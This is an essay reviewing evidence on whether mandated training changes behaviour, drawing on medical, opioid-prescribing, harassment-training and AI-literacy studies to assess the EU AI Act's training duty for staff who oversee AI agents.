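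Nobody seems to have randomised a medical training mandate, so researchers have used weaker methods. The weakest is to compare the same people before and after training. A better method, called difference-in-differences, is to compare the change in states that introduced a mandate with the change in states that didn't. If risky prescriptions fall by 10% in states with a mandate and by 8% elsewhere, the mandate's estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups of states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not hold, because legislators often act when a problem is getting worse, or as part of a wider campaign that has its own effects.

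Mandates do appear to increase knowledge. Vandergrift, Gray and Weng found that American general internists scored higher on a recertification exam after their states introduced training requirements or increased the annual hours required. The rise was enough to move a doctor from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Before these changes, scores were similar in the states that made them and the states that didn't, which makes the comparison more credible. However, the exam tests what doctors know, so the finding supports the second premise rather than the third.

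### Courses on prescribing opioids

Much of the research on doctors' behaviour after required courses concerns opioids, because American regulators turned to education in response to the overdose crisis. The largest study of individual prescribers is *Impact of the extended-release/long-acting opioid analgesics risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, by Secrest, Phillips, Cepeda and colleagues. They followed 24,428 prescribers for a year before and a year after training on long-acting opioids under a federal safety programme.

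Prescribing changed very little. Some opioids are meant only for patients whose bodies have adapted to opioids. The share of other patients who received them fell by 0.69 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.78 to a rise of 0.40. The share of patients who also took benzodiazepines, sedatives that are dangerous in combination with opioids, fell by 0.94 points. That fall was statistically significant, but the researchers concluded that none of the changes was clinically relevant.

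The study had no untrained group, and opioid prescribing was falling across the country in the same years, so the training probably looked more effective than it was. A fall of less than a point might have happened without any course. Secrest and colleagues don't describe attendance as compulsory, so their result applies to a regulator's course and only indirectly to mandatory training.

The evidence on state mandates is more confusing. In *High-Dose Opioid Prescribing in Individuals with Acute Pain*, Bradford, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences on insurance records for 2.4 million people. High-dose treatment episodes increased after states required doctors to take courses on treating pain. From about a year and a half after the rule began, there were 50% to 75% more episodes than expected from the comparison. Limits on the length of a first prescription were associated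 with fewer high-dose episodes.

The courses may have persuaded some doctors that they had been undertreating pain, or the states that passed these rules may already have been following a different trend. The estimate is too uncertain to show that training caused harm, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that a compulsory course is at least harmless.

*A Longitudinal Multivariable Analysis* (2024) examined opioid prescribing to older surgical patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Mandated pain courses did not affect whether patients received opioids, but in the following years patients who received them got slightly fewer days' supply, as intended. The researchers suspected that broader social trends explained more of the change in prescribing than state policies did.

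Doctors' stated intentions can also make a mandate look successful. A 2012 Kentucky law required training in opioid prescribing. Chahal and Northrip (2019) report in *Tackling the Opioid Epidemic* that one provider trained 8,893 people, and that more than 6,000 of them committed to changing their practice. They say these commitments led to more prescriptions of buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction. But buprenorphine treatment per person rose by about 62% across the United States between 2012 and 2016, so prescriptions in Kentucky would probably have risen without the law.

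### Courses on treating addiction

That national figure comes from the most favourable study of a mandate. Stein, Saloner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment*, used pharmacy records from 2006 to 2018 to see what happened when states required more education about addiction. Until the end of 2022, doctors needed federal permission to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, and usually had to take an eight-hour course to get it. Some states required further training for these prescribers, and others required all doctors to study addiction before renewing their licences.

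Both rules were associated with large increases in treatment. In the first year of the extra requirement for prescribers, patients received 8.5 more months of treatment per 1,000 residents than expected. In the fifth year, they received 14.4 more (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 26.3). For the licence requirement, the increase was 7.0 months in the first year and 11.4 in the fifth. Stein and colleagues suggest that the courses made doctors more confident about treating complicated patients. They calculate that an increase of just over 10 months per 1,000 residents would put another 333 people in treatment in a county of 200,000.

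These effects are suspiciously large. The national average in 2018 was 22.8 months per 1,000 residents, and the first-year effect of the extra prescriber training is more than a third of that. The increase also began in the 12 months before each rule took effect. The researchers therefore measured from 13 months before, so their estimates include any rise before the deadline. Some of that rise may have come from clinicians who trained before they had to, but states about to require addiction courses may also have been funding clinics and recruiting prescribers. The researchers lacked the data to account for several other policies.

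Schuler, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers*, used the same kind of records and found that mandated addiction courses made no significant difference, in any of the first three years, to the share of prescribers who treat at least 30 patients a month. This is consistent with the earlier result, because treatment could grow while the share stayed the same, but it suggests that the courses didn't turn many occasional prescribers into high-volume ones. Schuler and colleagues also note that many clinicians who trained for and obtained the federal permission never prescribed buprenorphine.

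The evidence on longer courses is no clearer. Nurse practitioners, who can prescribe many drugs themselves, needed 24 hours of training for the same permission, 16 more than doctors. *The impact of CARA mandates on nurse practitioner controlled substance prescribing* (Klein, Hartung and Markwardt, 2022) compared 187 nurse practitioners in Oregon who obtained permission with 3,134 who didn't. Between 2016 and 2018, the number of patients prescribed both opioids and benzodiazepines fell by about two per trained nurse practitioner, relative to the others. But the trained group also wrote more opioid prescriptions per patient.

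A good course should reduce dangerous combinations, but the fall might have happened without one, since the trained group had chosen to treat addiction. They were twice as likely as the comparison group to specialise in psychiatry, and they already prescribed more opioids and benzodiazepines before the training. The comparison also combines the effects of all 24 hours of training with those of the new permission and the new patients it brought, so it can't isolate the effect of the additional 16 hours.

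### The eight-hour rule of 2023

The United States replaced the permission system with a much broader mandate. Since 27 June 2023, nearly everyone who registers to prescribe controlled drugs has had to complete a one-time eight hours of addiction training. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *MAT & MATE Acts* explains that prescribers can spread the hours over several sessions and count the course they took under the old system.

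This rule is probably the closest medical counterpart to Article 4, because it covers a whole workforce regardless of interest. No published study seems to isolate its effect on prescribing. Lai, Good and colleagues (2025), in *Buprenorphine prescribing comfort level among family medicine providers*, surveyed staff at one Minnesota institution 14 months after the rule began, but they asked about completion and attitudes. The effect is also hard to isolate because the rule applies nationwide, which leaves no states for comparison, and because it began only six months after the old permission system ended.

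Researchers could still test the course by comparing prescribers with different renewal dates. Prescribers meet the requirement when they register or renew, so those with early renewal dates had to train sooner, much as hospital staff in the phishing study by Ho's team had different deadlines. If the course works, prescribing should change first among those with early dates.

*At a Crossroads* reports that in April 2021 the government exempted prescribers with 30 or fewer buprenorphine patients from a required eight-hour training course. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) summarises a study of monthly trends, which found that relaxing the training requirement was largely not associated with changes in prescribing. After the government abolished the special permission needed to prescribe buprenorphine, there were more prescribers, each with fewer patients on average. So the course doesn't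 seem to have been a major barrier. The study counted only patients and prescriptions, so it couldn't show whether untrained prescribers treated people less well.

### Would a clerk respond like a doctor?

There are good reasons to expect a compulsory AI course to have less effect than the courses in the Cochrane trials. Doctors choose many of their courses, value the skill, and can often see whether a patient gets better. ACCME argues that participation far exceeds what licence and certification rules would produce, and attributes this to curiosity and commitment. As an accreditor, ACCME has an interest in that explanation, but it is surely true of many doctors. A clerk who oversees an AI agent takes the course her employer picked and gets much less feedback.

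Doctors aren't always willing to take required courses either. In *Emergency physicians perspectives of state continuing medical education requirements for medical licensure*, 70.8% of physicians in states that prescribe topics thought those requirements unlikely to improve patient care. In this respect doctors resemble staff who must take AI training, but the comparison is still weak because the good results come mainly from trials of courses in general, and the results for prescribed topics are much less consistent.

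Volunteers may need a course least. Stein's team argue that clinicians already interested in addiction will choose courses on it, while a mandate can reach those who never would. This fits the Cochrane finding that poorer starting practice was associated with larger gains. A clerk who has never opened an order record could improve more than a colleague who signed up for an AI course because she already worries about mistakes. The clerk's task can also be simpler than a doctor's if the course concentrates on one check.

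That reply is convincing for simple routines, but much less so for the harder part of the job, where the clerk has to judge whether a plausible message is true. It is therefore reasonable to hope for four more supervisors in every hundred from a compulsory course that teaches one specific check, but a general hour on AI would probably achieve less. The shop could improve the odds by telling clerks each week which approved refunds turned out to be mistakes. This form of audit and feedback would give them some of what doctors learn from their patients.

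## Anti-harassment training, legal protection and backfire

Most of the medical trials tested courses meant to improve patient care. Employers can also run a course to show a court that they tried to prevent a problem. American employers have had this reason to run sexual harassment training for decades, and some studies suggest that the training can do harm.

### How training became a legal defence

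The main American law against discrimination at work, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, doesn't require harassment training. Training became useful to employers in court after two Supreme Court rulings of 26 June 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The Court made employers liable by default when a manager harasses a subordinate, but allowed a defence if the manager hadn't taken formal action against the victim, such as firing or demoting her. The employer has to prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the protection the employer offered (*Faragher*, FindLaw).

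Neither part of the defence mentions training. Boca Raton lost because it had never given its beach staff its harassment policy and had not tried to monitor their managers. The policy also didn't assure staff that they could complain to someone other than the harasser.

*Sex Harassment Training Must Change* (Bisom-Rapp, 2018) explains how training became evidence of reasonable care. In 1999, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, recommended training for all employees where feasible. That year, the Supreme Court ruled that employers who try in good faith to comply with the law shouldn't have to pay punitive damages, because the law encourages them to educate their staff. Judges often mention training when they consider a defence of reasonable care or good faith. In January 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 2024 harassment guidance but confirmed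 that the Supreme Court's precedents still apply (EEOC, 2026).

Personnel professionals had recommended harassment training since the late 1970s, before the rulings, and after 1980 some of them wrongly suggested that the law required it. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*, by the sociologists Dobbin and Kalev (2020), reports that 75% of American companies had mandatory programmes for all employees by 1997. The Supreme Court therefore gave legal weight to something most employers already did, although hardly anyone had checked whether it worked.

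### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, whose theory Bisom-Rapp summarises, explains how this can happen. A law sets a general goal without specifying how to meet it. Lawyers and personnel departments then devise policies, complaint procedures and courses that signal effort but disrupt the company as little as possible, a practice known as symbolic compliance. As more employers adopt these measures, they come to look like good practice. Judges eventually accept them as evidence of compliance without asking whether they work, so the organisations the law is meant to regulate end up deciding what it requires.

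Edelman measured the last step by counting how often federal district courts deferred to employers' anti-harassment policies and complaint procedures, meaning the courts treated them as relevant without assessing their effects. Courts deferred in about 24% of opinions in the 12 years before the 1998 rulings and in about 58% afterwards. Employers didn't always win these cases, but deference made a win much more likely. Edelman didn't count training separately. Bisom-Rapp sees no reason why training would help employers any less, which is plausible.

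Williams, Tippett and Ramdin (2025) report in *Mind the Gap(s)* that courts still often require only that an employer has a policy and a complaint procedure. An employee can prove that her manager harassed her and still lose the case because she didn't complain internally. Only about one in four women who experience harassment make an internal complaint.

An employer in this position needs a course that everyone has attended and that looks like other employers' courses. Such a course can still be good, and many personnel departments surely want to prevent harassment. But the employer gets the legal benefit even if the course fails, so it has less reason to check whether the course works.

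This is a problem for the first premise, that a legal duty leads employers to provide suitable training. The law plainly gets employers to provide some training, and it may affect the content too. Kmec, Hirsh and Skaggs (2016), in *Workplace Regulation of Sexual Harassment and Federal and State-Level Legal Environments*, found that private companies had more elaborate training programmes in states that regulated harassment more, but found no such link with federal regulation. But elaborate training isn't necessarily suitable. In 2018, New York City required employers to cover bystander intervention, which teaches people to step in when they see harassment. The city offered a free 45-minute online course that covers five topics. If each topic gets equal time, bystander intervention gets nine minutes, whereas the versions that did well in studies of students and soldiers took several hours,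 with a live trainer.

### Could the same happen with Article 4?

The EU's AI literacy duty has most of the features that make harassment training useful as legal protection. It requires "measures" without specifying them, and a company that keeps the attendance records the German regulator recommends will have much the same documentation as an American employer preparing for a harassment case.

Employers may also influence the standard itself. If the European Commission bases its practical examples of compliance on practices that organisations have submitted to it, employers will have helped define what counts as enough to comply. This is speculation about how officials and judges will behave, since courts have had little chance to decide how much legal weight a training record has.

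The American comparison also fails in some respects. The 1998 defence can defeat a victim's claim altogether, but Article 4 gives no such protection to an employer who complied with it. A national court could accept the attendance list as some evidence of care and still find the shop liable. One of the two parts of the American defence is also that the victim failed to use the employer's procedures, and a customer whose private notes the agent leaked had no procedure to use.

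The shop loses money on every wrongful refund, so it has a reason to want a course that works even if no court ever examines it. That reason is weaker when the agent's error hurts the customer instead, for example by leaking her data or refusing a refund she was owed. Purely symbolic training is therefore more likely for errors that hurt customers than for errors that hurt the shop.

### What happened at 805 companies

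An EEOC task force reviewed about 30 years of research, and its leaders concluded in 2016 that they couldn't determine whether training alone prevents harassment. Bisom-Rapp reports that they thought training could teach people what counts as harassment but was less likely to change attitudes, and might sometimes have the opposite effect. According to a summary of their findings on the website of the law firm Weintraub, much of the training had been "too focused on simply avoiding legal liability".

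The effect of harassment training is hard to measure, partly because training may change what people report. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) describes surveys of American federal workers in which 42% of women reported harassment in 1980, when training was almost unknown. The figure was still 42% in 1987, when three-quarters of the workforce had taken a course, and it was 44% in 1994. The training may have had no effect, or it may have reduced harassment while teaching women to recognise more of it, which could leave the figures roughly unchanged.

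Dobbin and Kalev therefore measured women's share of management jobs, which doesn't depend on anyone reporting harassment. Women often quit after harassment, so a programme that reduces it should leave more women in management. They asked 805 private employers which programmes they had introduced between 1971 and 2002, and when. They combined the answers with the workforce figures that larger employers send to the government each year. They then compared each workplace before and after a programme began, and adjusted for its other personnel policies, the local workforce, and trends in its state and industry.

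The table gives the average changes from their 2020 article. Manager training is a separate course for managers, while employee training is for everybody.

| Women in management | After manager training | After employee training |
|---|---|---|
| White | up more than 6% | down more than 5% |
| African American | up 5% | no clear change |
| Asian American | up 5% | no clear change |
| Latina | up 2% | no clear change |

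These are relative changes, so the changes in percentage points are smaller. White women held 26% of management jobs in the average workplace in 2002, so a 5% fall would reduce their share to about 25%. Black women held 1.8%, so a 5% rise would bring their share to 1.9%. The increase for Latinas wasn't statistically significant in the 2019 analysis.

The changes were larger in some workplaces. Where women held the fewest management jobs, white women's share of them rose by 16% after manager training. Where women held the most, the three minority groups' shares rose by 14% to 16%, but white women's share fell after employee training. Dobbin and Kalev suggest that women managers make the programmes work better because they are more likely to believe complaints, but that men feel threatened once women, particularly white women, hold many of the senior jobs.

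Both ideas are reasonable, but they predict opposite effects of having more women managers, so together they could explain many different results. The researchers also studied complaint procedures. Three programmes, four groups of women and four kinds of workplace give 48 estimates, and about two would look significant by chance if no programme had any effect.

Women's share of management is also an indirect measure of harassment. It can rise because a company promotes more women for other reasons or because men leave, and it barely reflects what happens to women in a warehouse or on a support desk. Dobbin and Kalev checked one alternative explanation, that manager training helps women only by signalling that the company favours equality. If that were true, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it didn't.

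Comparing a workplace with itself over time controls for anything that stays the same, such as its industry, but not for other changes around the time training starts. If a company started training all its employees after a harassment lawsuit, when women were already leaving, the course would wrongly appear to have caused their departures. A new chief executive who introduced manager training and also promoted women would make the training look more effective than it was. The employers were also recalling dates from up to three decades earlier, and the data end before online courses became common.

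The 2020 article calls the programmes that the Supreme Court favoured "little more than managerial snake oil" and says they do more harm than good. The data on employee training support a weaker conclusion. They show no sign that the training helped, and a possible loss for one of the four groups.

### Suspects and allies

Dobbin and Kalev think the two kinds of training had different results because they treat trainees differently. Employee courses usually list forbidden behaviour and its punishments, which treats the men taking them as potential offenders. Making the course compulsory suggests that they wouldn't otherwise care. Manager courses teach people to look for signs of trouble among others and how to intervene, which treats them as the victims' allies.

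Some laboratory research supports the first half of this explanation. Men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass sometimes scored even higher after a course on forbidden behaviour. In another study, training made men more likely to blame the victim and less willing to report harassment. Dobbin and Kalev also note that a 2018 US National Academies report described similar problems in universities. According to the report, training can provoke a backlash among men, and women seldom use complaint procedures because they distrust them and fear retaliation.

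The company data can't show that the message made the difference, because the audience also differed. Managers, unlike most employees, can move a harasser to another team or start disciplinary proceedings. Manager training might work because it reaches people with the power to use it, and a course with the same message might achieve much less with their subordinates.

### Women who became less willing to report

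Training can also backfire on the people it is meant to protect. After a federal investigation, a large public university in the western United States agreed to train about 27,000 students on sexual misconduct. Each student had to attend a one-hour lecture and a half-hour discussion. Researchers surveyed 1,225 students in 2017 and 2018. They assigned the students, randomly or nearly so, to answer either just before or just after their session.

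The share of women who said they would probably report an assault to the university was almost 13 percentage points lower after the training, which was partly meant to increase reporting. Men's answers hardly changed. Women were also somewhat more likely to expect retaliation if they reported, although that difference could have been due to chance.

In interviews, several women said the training had made reporting seem like a lot of work, and some doubted that reporting would achieve anything. The researchers also suggest that the course used the word "assault" for some experiences that students considered normal, and that women resisted applying the word to their own lives. Alternatively, women surveyed before the session may have given the answer they thought was expected, since they knew its topic. The survey measured intentions within minutes of the course, so it can't show whether fewer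 women went on to report.

The same survey suggests that training can make people readier to see misconduct without making them better at telling it from innocent behaviour. After the session, women were about 10 percentage points more likely to call it misconduct when a student shows classmates nude pictures of another student. They were also about 11 points more likely to call it misconduct when a student tells someone that she looks good in her new jeans, which the researchers considered harmless. If the first counts as a hit and the second as a false alarm, a rough calculation puts women's ability to tell the two apart (d′) at about 2 both before and after the session. The course may have taught women to judge this way, because the trainers had sometimes advised students to get consent before making suggestive remarks.

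By contrast, scientists who do fieldwork said they were more likely to report incidents after interactive, peer-led training sessions. However, reports to institutions remained low (Cronin, Zavaleta and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault*).

### The randomised trials

Very few studies of harassment prevention measure harassment in a controlled trial. A review published by Comcare, an Australian government agency, began with 11,562 articles on workplace sexual harassment and found 14 relevant studies of ways to reduce it. Two notable randomised trials both reported some positive results.

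In *Tackling Sexual Harassment*, Sharma tested up to five hours of in-person training for men in randomly chosen classes at colleges in Delhi. The sessions covered the law and how to support victims, then discussed anonymous accounts by women at the men's own colleges. Three to four months later, women in those classes reported less harassment by classmates than women in the other classes did. The difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations), but the most serious forms, such as groping, fell from 1% to zero.

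The design deals with the problem of awareness, because Sharma had told the women in every class what counts as harassment before the training began. The men's beliefs about how strongly their peers disapproved of harassment changed, but their own attitudes changed little.

According to Sharma's abstract, the training reduced harassment for up to three years, but the long-run estimate was noisier and not statistically significant, perhaps because women had to recall events from much earlier due to the pandemic. The training also reduced romantic relationships between classmates by 1.3 percentage points, from 2.3% in the untrained classes. Sharma's explanation is that when all the men behave well in front of their peers, women find it harder to tell who is sincere, so they keep their distance.

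The second trial, in the Norwegian military, gave recruits information through an enrolment survey at an eight-week boot camp rather than through a course. Recruits in randomly chosen rooms read in the survey that most of their peers regard sexual jokes as harassment and that women do as well as men on military performance tests. Folke (2026), in *Combating tolerance for sexual harassment with information*, reports that these recruits immediately became less tolerant of harassment. About half of the effect remained eight weeks later, and there was no backlash among those who had been most tolerant at the start.

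Reported harassment also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Recruits who had read the information were more likely to see a problem in a written scenario, so they probably also noticed and reported more incidents in their own rooms, which could have hidden a real improvement. A shop would have the same problem if it judged a course by the number of agent errors that clerks report, because the number might rise if the clerks paid more attention or if the agent got worse.

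Neither trial tested an employer's annual course. Five hours with a trainer is far more than most staff get, and the Norwegian recruits may not have realised that anyone was trying to influence them. But the trials are evidence against the idea that every attempt to teach people about harassment provokes a backlash. They also suggest that beliefs about what colleagues think can matter as much as knowledge of the rules.

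### Bystander training

Bystander programmes come closest to the role Dobbin and Kalev recommend. Dobbin and Kalev cite a combined analysis of college campus studies in which trained students felt more able to intervene, were more willing to do so, and reported helping more often. In a pilot study at a US Army base, soldiers who had taken such a course were more likely than others to say, four months later, that they had intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking.

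This is better evidence than a quiz because it covers people's behavior over several months, but it relies on self-reports. Someone who has spent hours learning to intervene is more likely to remember a small intervention, or to describe an awkward remark at a party as one. These studies also count interventions rather than harassment, so they support the third premise better than the fifth. Bystander training is promising, but there is no good estimate of how much harassment it prevents at work.

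### Two courses for the clerk

Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches among people who supervise AI agents, so applying them to the refund clerk is inference.

A course that treated her as a suspect would begin with the ways staff misuse AI and list what she must not do, such as pasting customer records into a chatbot or approving a refund without reading it. It would remind her that she is accountable for every approval and have her sign a form at the end. The rules might all be sensible, but if she mainly learns that a bad approval is her fault, she has a reason to keep quiet when she notices an hour later that she has made one. The shop needs to know about the mistake because the agent may be repeating it with other customers.

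A course that gave her a role would begin with the agent's failures. It would show her two lookalike accounts and a false claim that a request is with Finance, and explain that she is best placed to stop such errors. She would learn how to pause the agent and who would support her if the pause proved unnecessary. Like the other course, it would tell her to read requests before approving them, but it would also teach her what to look for.

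The backlash seen in some harassment courses is probably less likely with AI literacy training. Those courses can seem to accuse men in general of something shameful, and few clerks would feel accused by a lesson on checking refunds. The university's experience is a more serious warning. If the course describes reporting as a form, a meeting and an inquiry into why the clerk approved the refund, clerks may decide that reporting isn't worth the trouble. A course that tells clerks that they are the final safeguard could also lead them to refuse valid refunds.

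How the shop responds to a mistake also matters. Dobbin and Kalev observe that companies that find an employee guilty of harassment often just send him to more training. The EEOC task force's 2016 report quotes a consultant whose client wanted a new course for managers who were still telling off-colour jokes after the last course. He replied that the question was why nobody had dealt with their behaviour. A shop that sends the clerk back to the course after each bad refund could make the same mistake by blaming her when the cause might be forty requests arriving at once.

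The results of the two randomised trials also support telling her, if it is true, that most of her colleagues open the order record before approving a refund and think she should too. That would take almost no effort. Giving her the authority to act would take more, but the results of manager training may depend on such authority, because the managers who took those courses could already intervene.

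## Whether people trained in AI catch its mistakes

In a handful of experiments, people with AI literacy training have worked with an AI system that made mistakes, some of which the researchers had planted. For an employer choosing an AI course, these experiments are more useful than studies of training on phishing, opioids or harassment. They bear on the last two premises of the case for mandated training: that a course changes the right behaviour, and that this behaviour prevents harm.

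### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual medical sources. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

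Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors also lowered the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses by about 18 points. ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication. If the scores average all six cases, the errors probably lowered scores on the three faulty cases by about twice the overall gap, because the other three recommendations were sound for both groups.

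This result doesn't show whether AI literacy training works, because the researchers randomised the errors, not the training. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's public registration, specifies that every doctor would complete the training before taking part, so the trial had no untrained doctors to compare with. If untrained doctors had lost 25 points to the same errors, the training would have removed almost half of the damage. If they had also lost 14 points, the training would have done nothing about this problem, and if they had lost only eight, it would have made things worse. The published result fits all three possibilities. It does show that people can spend 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate it critically, and still be misled by it.

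The trial also can't show whether the doctors became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT in every case would have avoided all the planted errors but lost all the good advice. The overall score combines these effects, so it doesn't isolate either the doctors' ability to tell good advice from bad or their caution.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source lowers doctors' scores. They have a point, since a false laboratory result would presumably do the same. The comparison group also had correct recommendations rather than none, so good advice may account for part of the 14-point gap. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested the two effects separately in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. The students' diagnoses were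 less accurate with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. If experienced doctors respond the same way, bad advice caused most of the gap in Pakistan.

The reply matters less to an employer than to a psychologist. The clerk is supposed to check the refund agent's work, so an agent that misleads her is a problem even if a colleague could have misled her just as easily.

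The same group ran another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which 60 AI-trained doctors worked with or without a language model. This design can show whether a language model helps trained doctors, but not whether they needed the training to benefit, because untrained doctors might have done just as well with the same model. A trial of behavioural nudges with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only people with AI training.

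### When the mistake comes from a colleague instead

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the source of an error matters. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the work deserved a 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. They randomly assigned which version each teacher saw and whether the proposed grade was attributed to a colleague or an AI system.

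The teachers then gave their own grades. When the proposed grade was harsh, theirs were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. The adjusted difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance for a colleague's proposal. When the proposed grade was lenient, theirs were between 1.8 and 1.9 points from the fair grade whichever source they believed it had, and the small difference between sources could easily have been due to chance.

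Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu look mostly right. A wrong grade from a colleague misled the teachers nearly as much as the same grade from a machine, even though anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. For one kind of error, the wrong grade misled them somewhat more when it was labeled as coming from AI.

At a refund desk, the equivalent harsh error is an AI agent wrongly refusing a refund. A clerk who responds as the teachers did will be slightly more inclined to let the agent's wrongful refusal stand than a colleague's. The shop also has the least reason to look for these mistakes, because the customer bears the cost.

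It isn't clear why strictness would make an AI more persuasive. Megalokonomou says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence. The teachers' ratings give this only weak support. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

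The experiment did not test training. Every proposed grade was also wrong, so a teacher who distrusted all of them would have looked like an excellent overseer. The experiment therefore can't measure how well teachers tell correct grades from incorrect ones.

### Consultants with and without an introduction to GPT-4

Somers's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity* describes the best-known experiment that gave AI training to only some professionals, though the experiment wasn't mainly about training. Researchers gave tasks to more than 700 people at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to use it.

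On a task that suited GPT-4, developing and launching a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 alone performed 38% better than those without AI, and those who also had the overview performed 42.5% better. For another task, the researchers chose material that GPT-4 would analyze incorrectly. The consultants had to use interview comments and financial data to tell a chief executive which of three brands to invest in. Their performance fell by 13 percentage points with GPT-4 alone and by 24 points with GPT-4 and the overview.

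If that extra drop is real, the overview did harm on the kind of task where an overseer would have been useful. The simplest explanation is that it made the consultants more willing to use GPT-4, which helps when GPT-4 is right and hurts when it's wrong. In the terms used for the refund clerk, the overview would have reduced their caution without improving their discrimination. The experiment can't confirm this, because each consultant did only one kind of task. Still, the result is a reason for concern about the productivity courses that, according to Velasco and colleagues, make up most corporate AI training.

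Consultants who used GPT-4 also wrote memos that justified their recommendations better, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged a memo by how well it read would have been more likely to approve it.

### Warning people about errors

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text meant to make readers suspicious of ChatGPT. They randomly assigned final-year high school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. The control text only introduced ChatGPT. The intervention text also explained how ChatGPT works, described its limitations and risks, showed screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the intervention text.

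They then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a suggested answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use the suggestion. Four of the suggestions were wrong, some of them visibly. In one puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted the answer.

Students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations accepted 48.7% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of its correct suggestions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they correctly decided whether to use ChatGPT's suggestions 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group.

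With 36 students, the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, the true effect on accepting wrong suggestions could be anywhere from a decrease of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The researchers also excluded five students who spent under 30 seconds on the longer text, so the trial provides little evidence about staff who don't pay attention to their training.

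The students rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. This bears on the fifth premise, because catching an error and correcting it are separate skills. For example, a clerk who refuses a refund because the account looks wrong still has to find the right customer.

Slowing down didn't clearly help either. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more correct ones. This suggests they were more cautious, so extra time alone shouldn't be expected to make staff better judges.

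### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested training closer to a real course. Students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if needed.

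Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the students this. A control group that hadn't attended the workshop did the same problems.

The workshop students accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they were more than twice as likely as the control group to ask a follow-up question (59.2% vs. 27.9%). Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the control group.

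The table describes both school studies using the terms of the refund example. "Bad suggestions" are wrong answers in the Estonian trial and incomplete prompts in the French one. The figures for discrimination and caution are rough because they come from group averages.

| | Rejected bad suggestions | Rejected good suggestions | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (c, lower is more cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
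| Estonia, control text | 44% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Estonia, text on limitations | 51% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| France, no workshop | 33% | 21% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| France, workshop | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The Estonian text made students more cautious and, if anything, worse at telling good answers from bad. The French workshop may have improved both caution and the ability to tell good answers from bad. But when Clerc and colleagues calculated that ability for each student, the averages were 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their own measure of caution showed no difference between the groups.

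Students from the workshop were also more accurate at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and the difference was statistically significant. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to showing that an AI course made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. However, each student judged only the answers to prompts they had accepted, so the two groups weren't judging the same set of answers.

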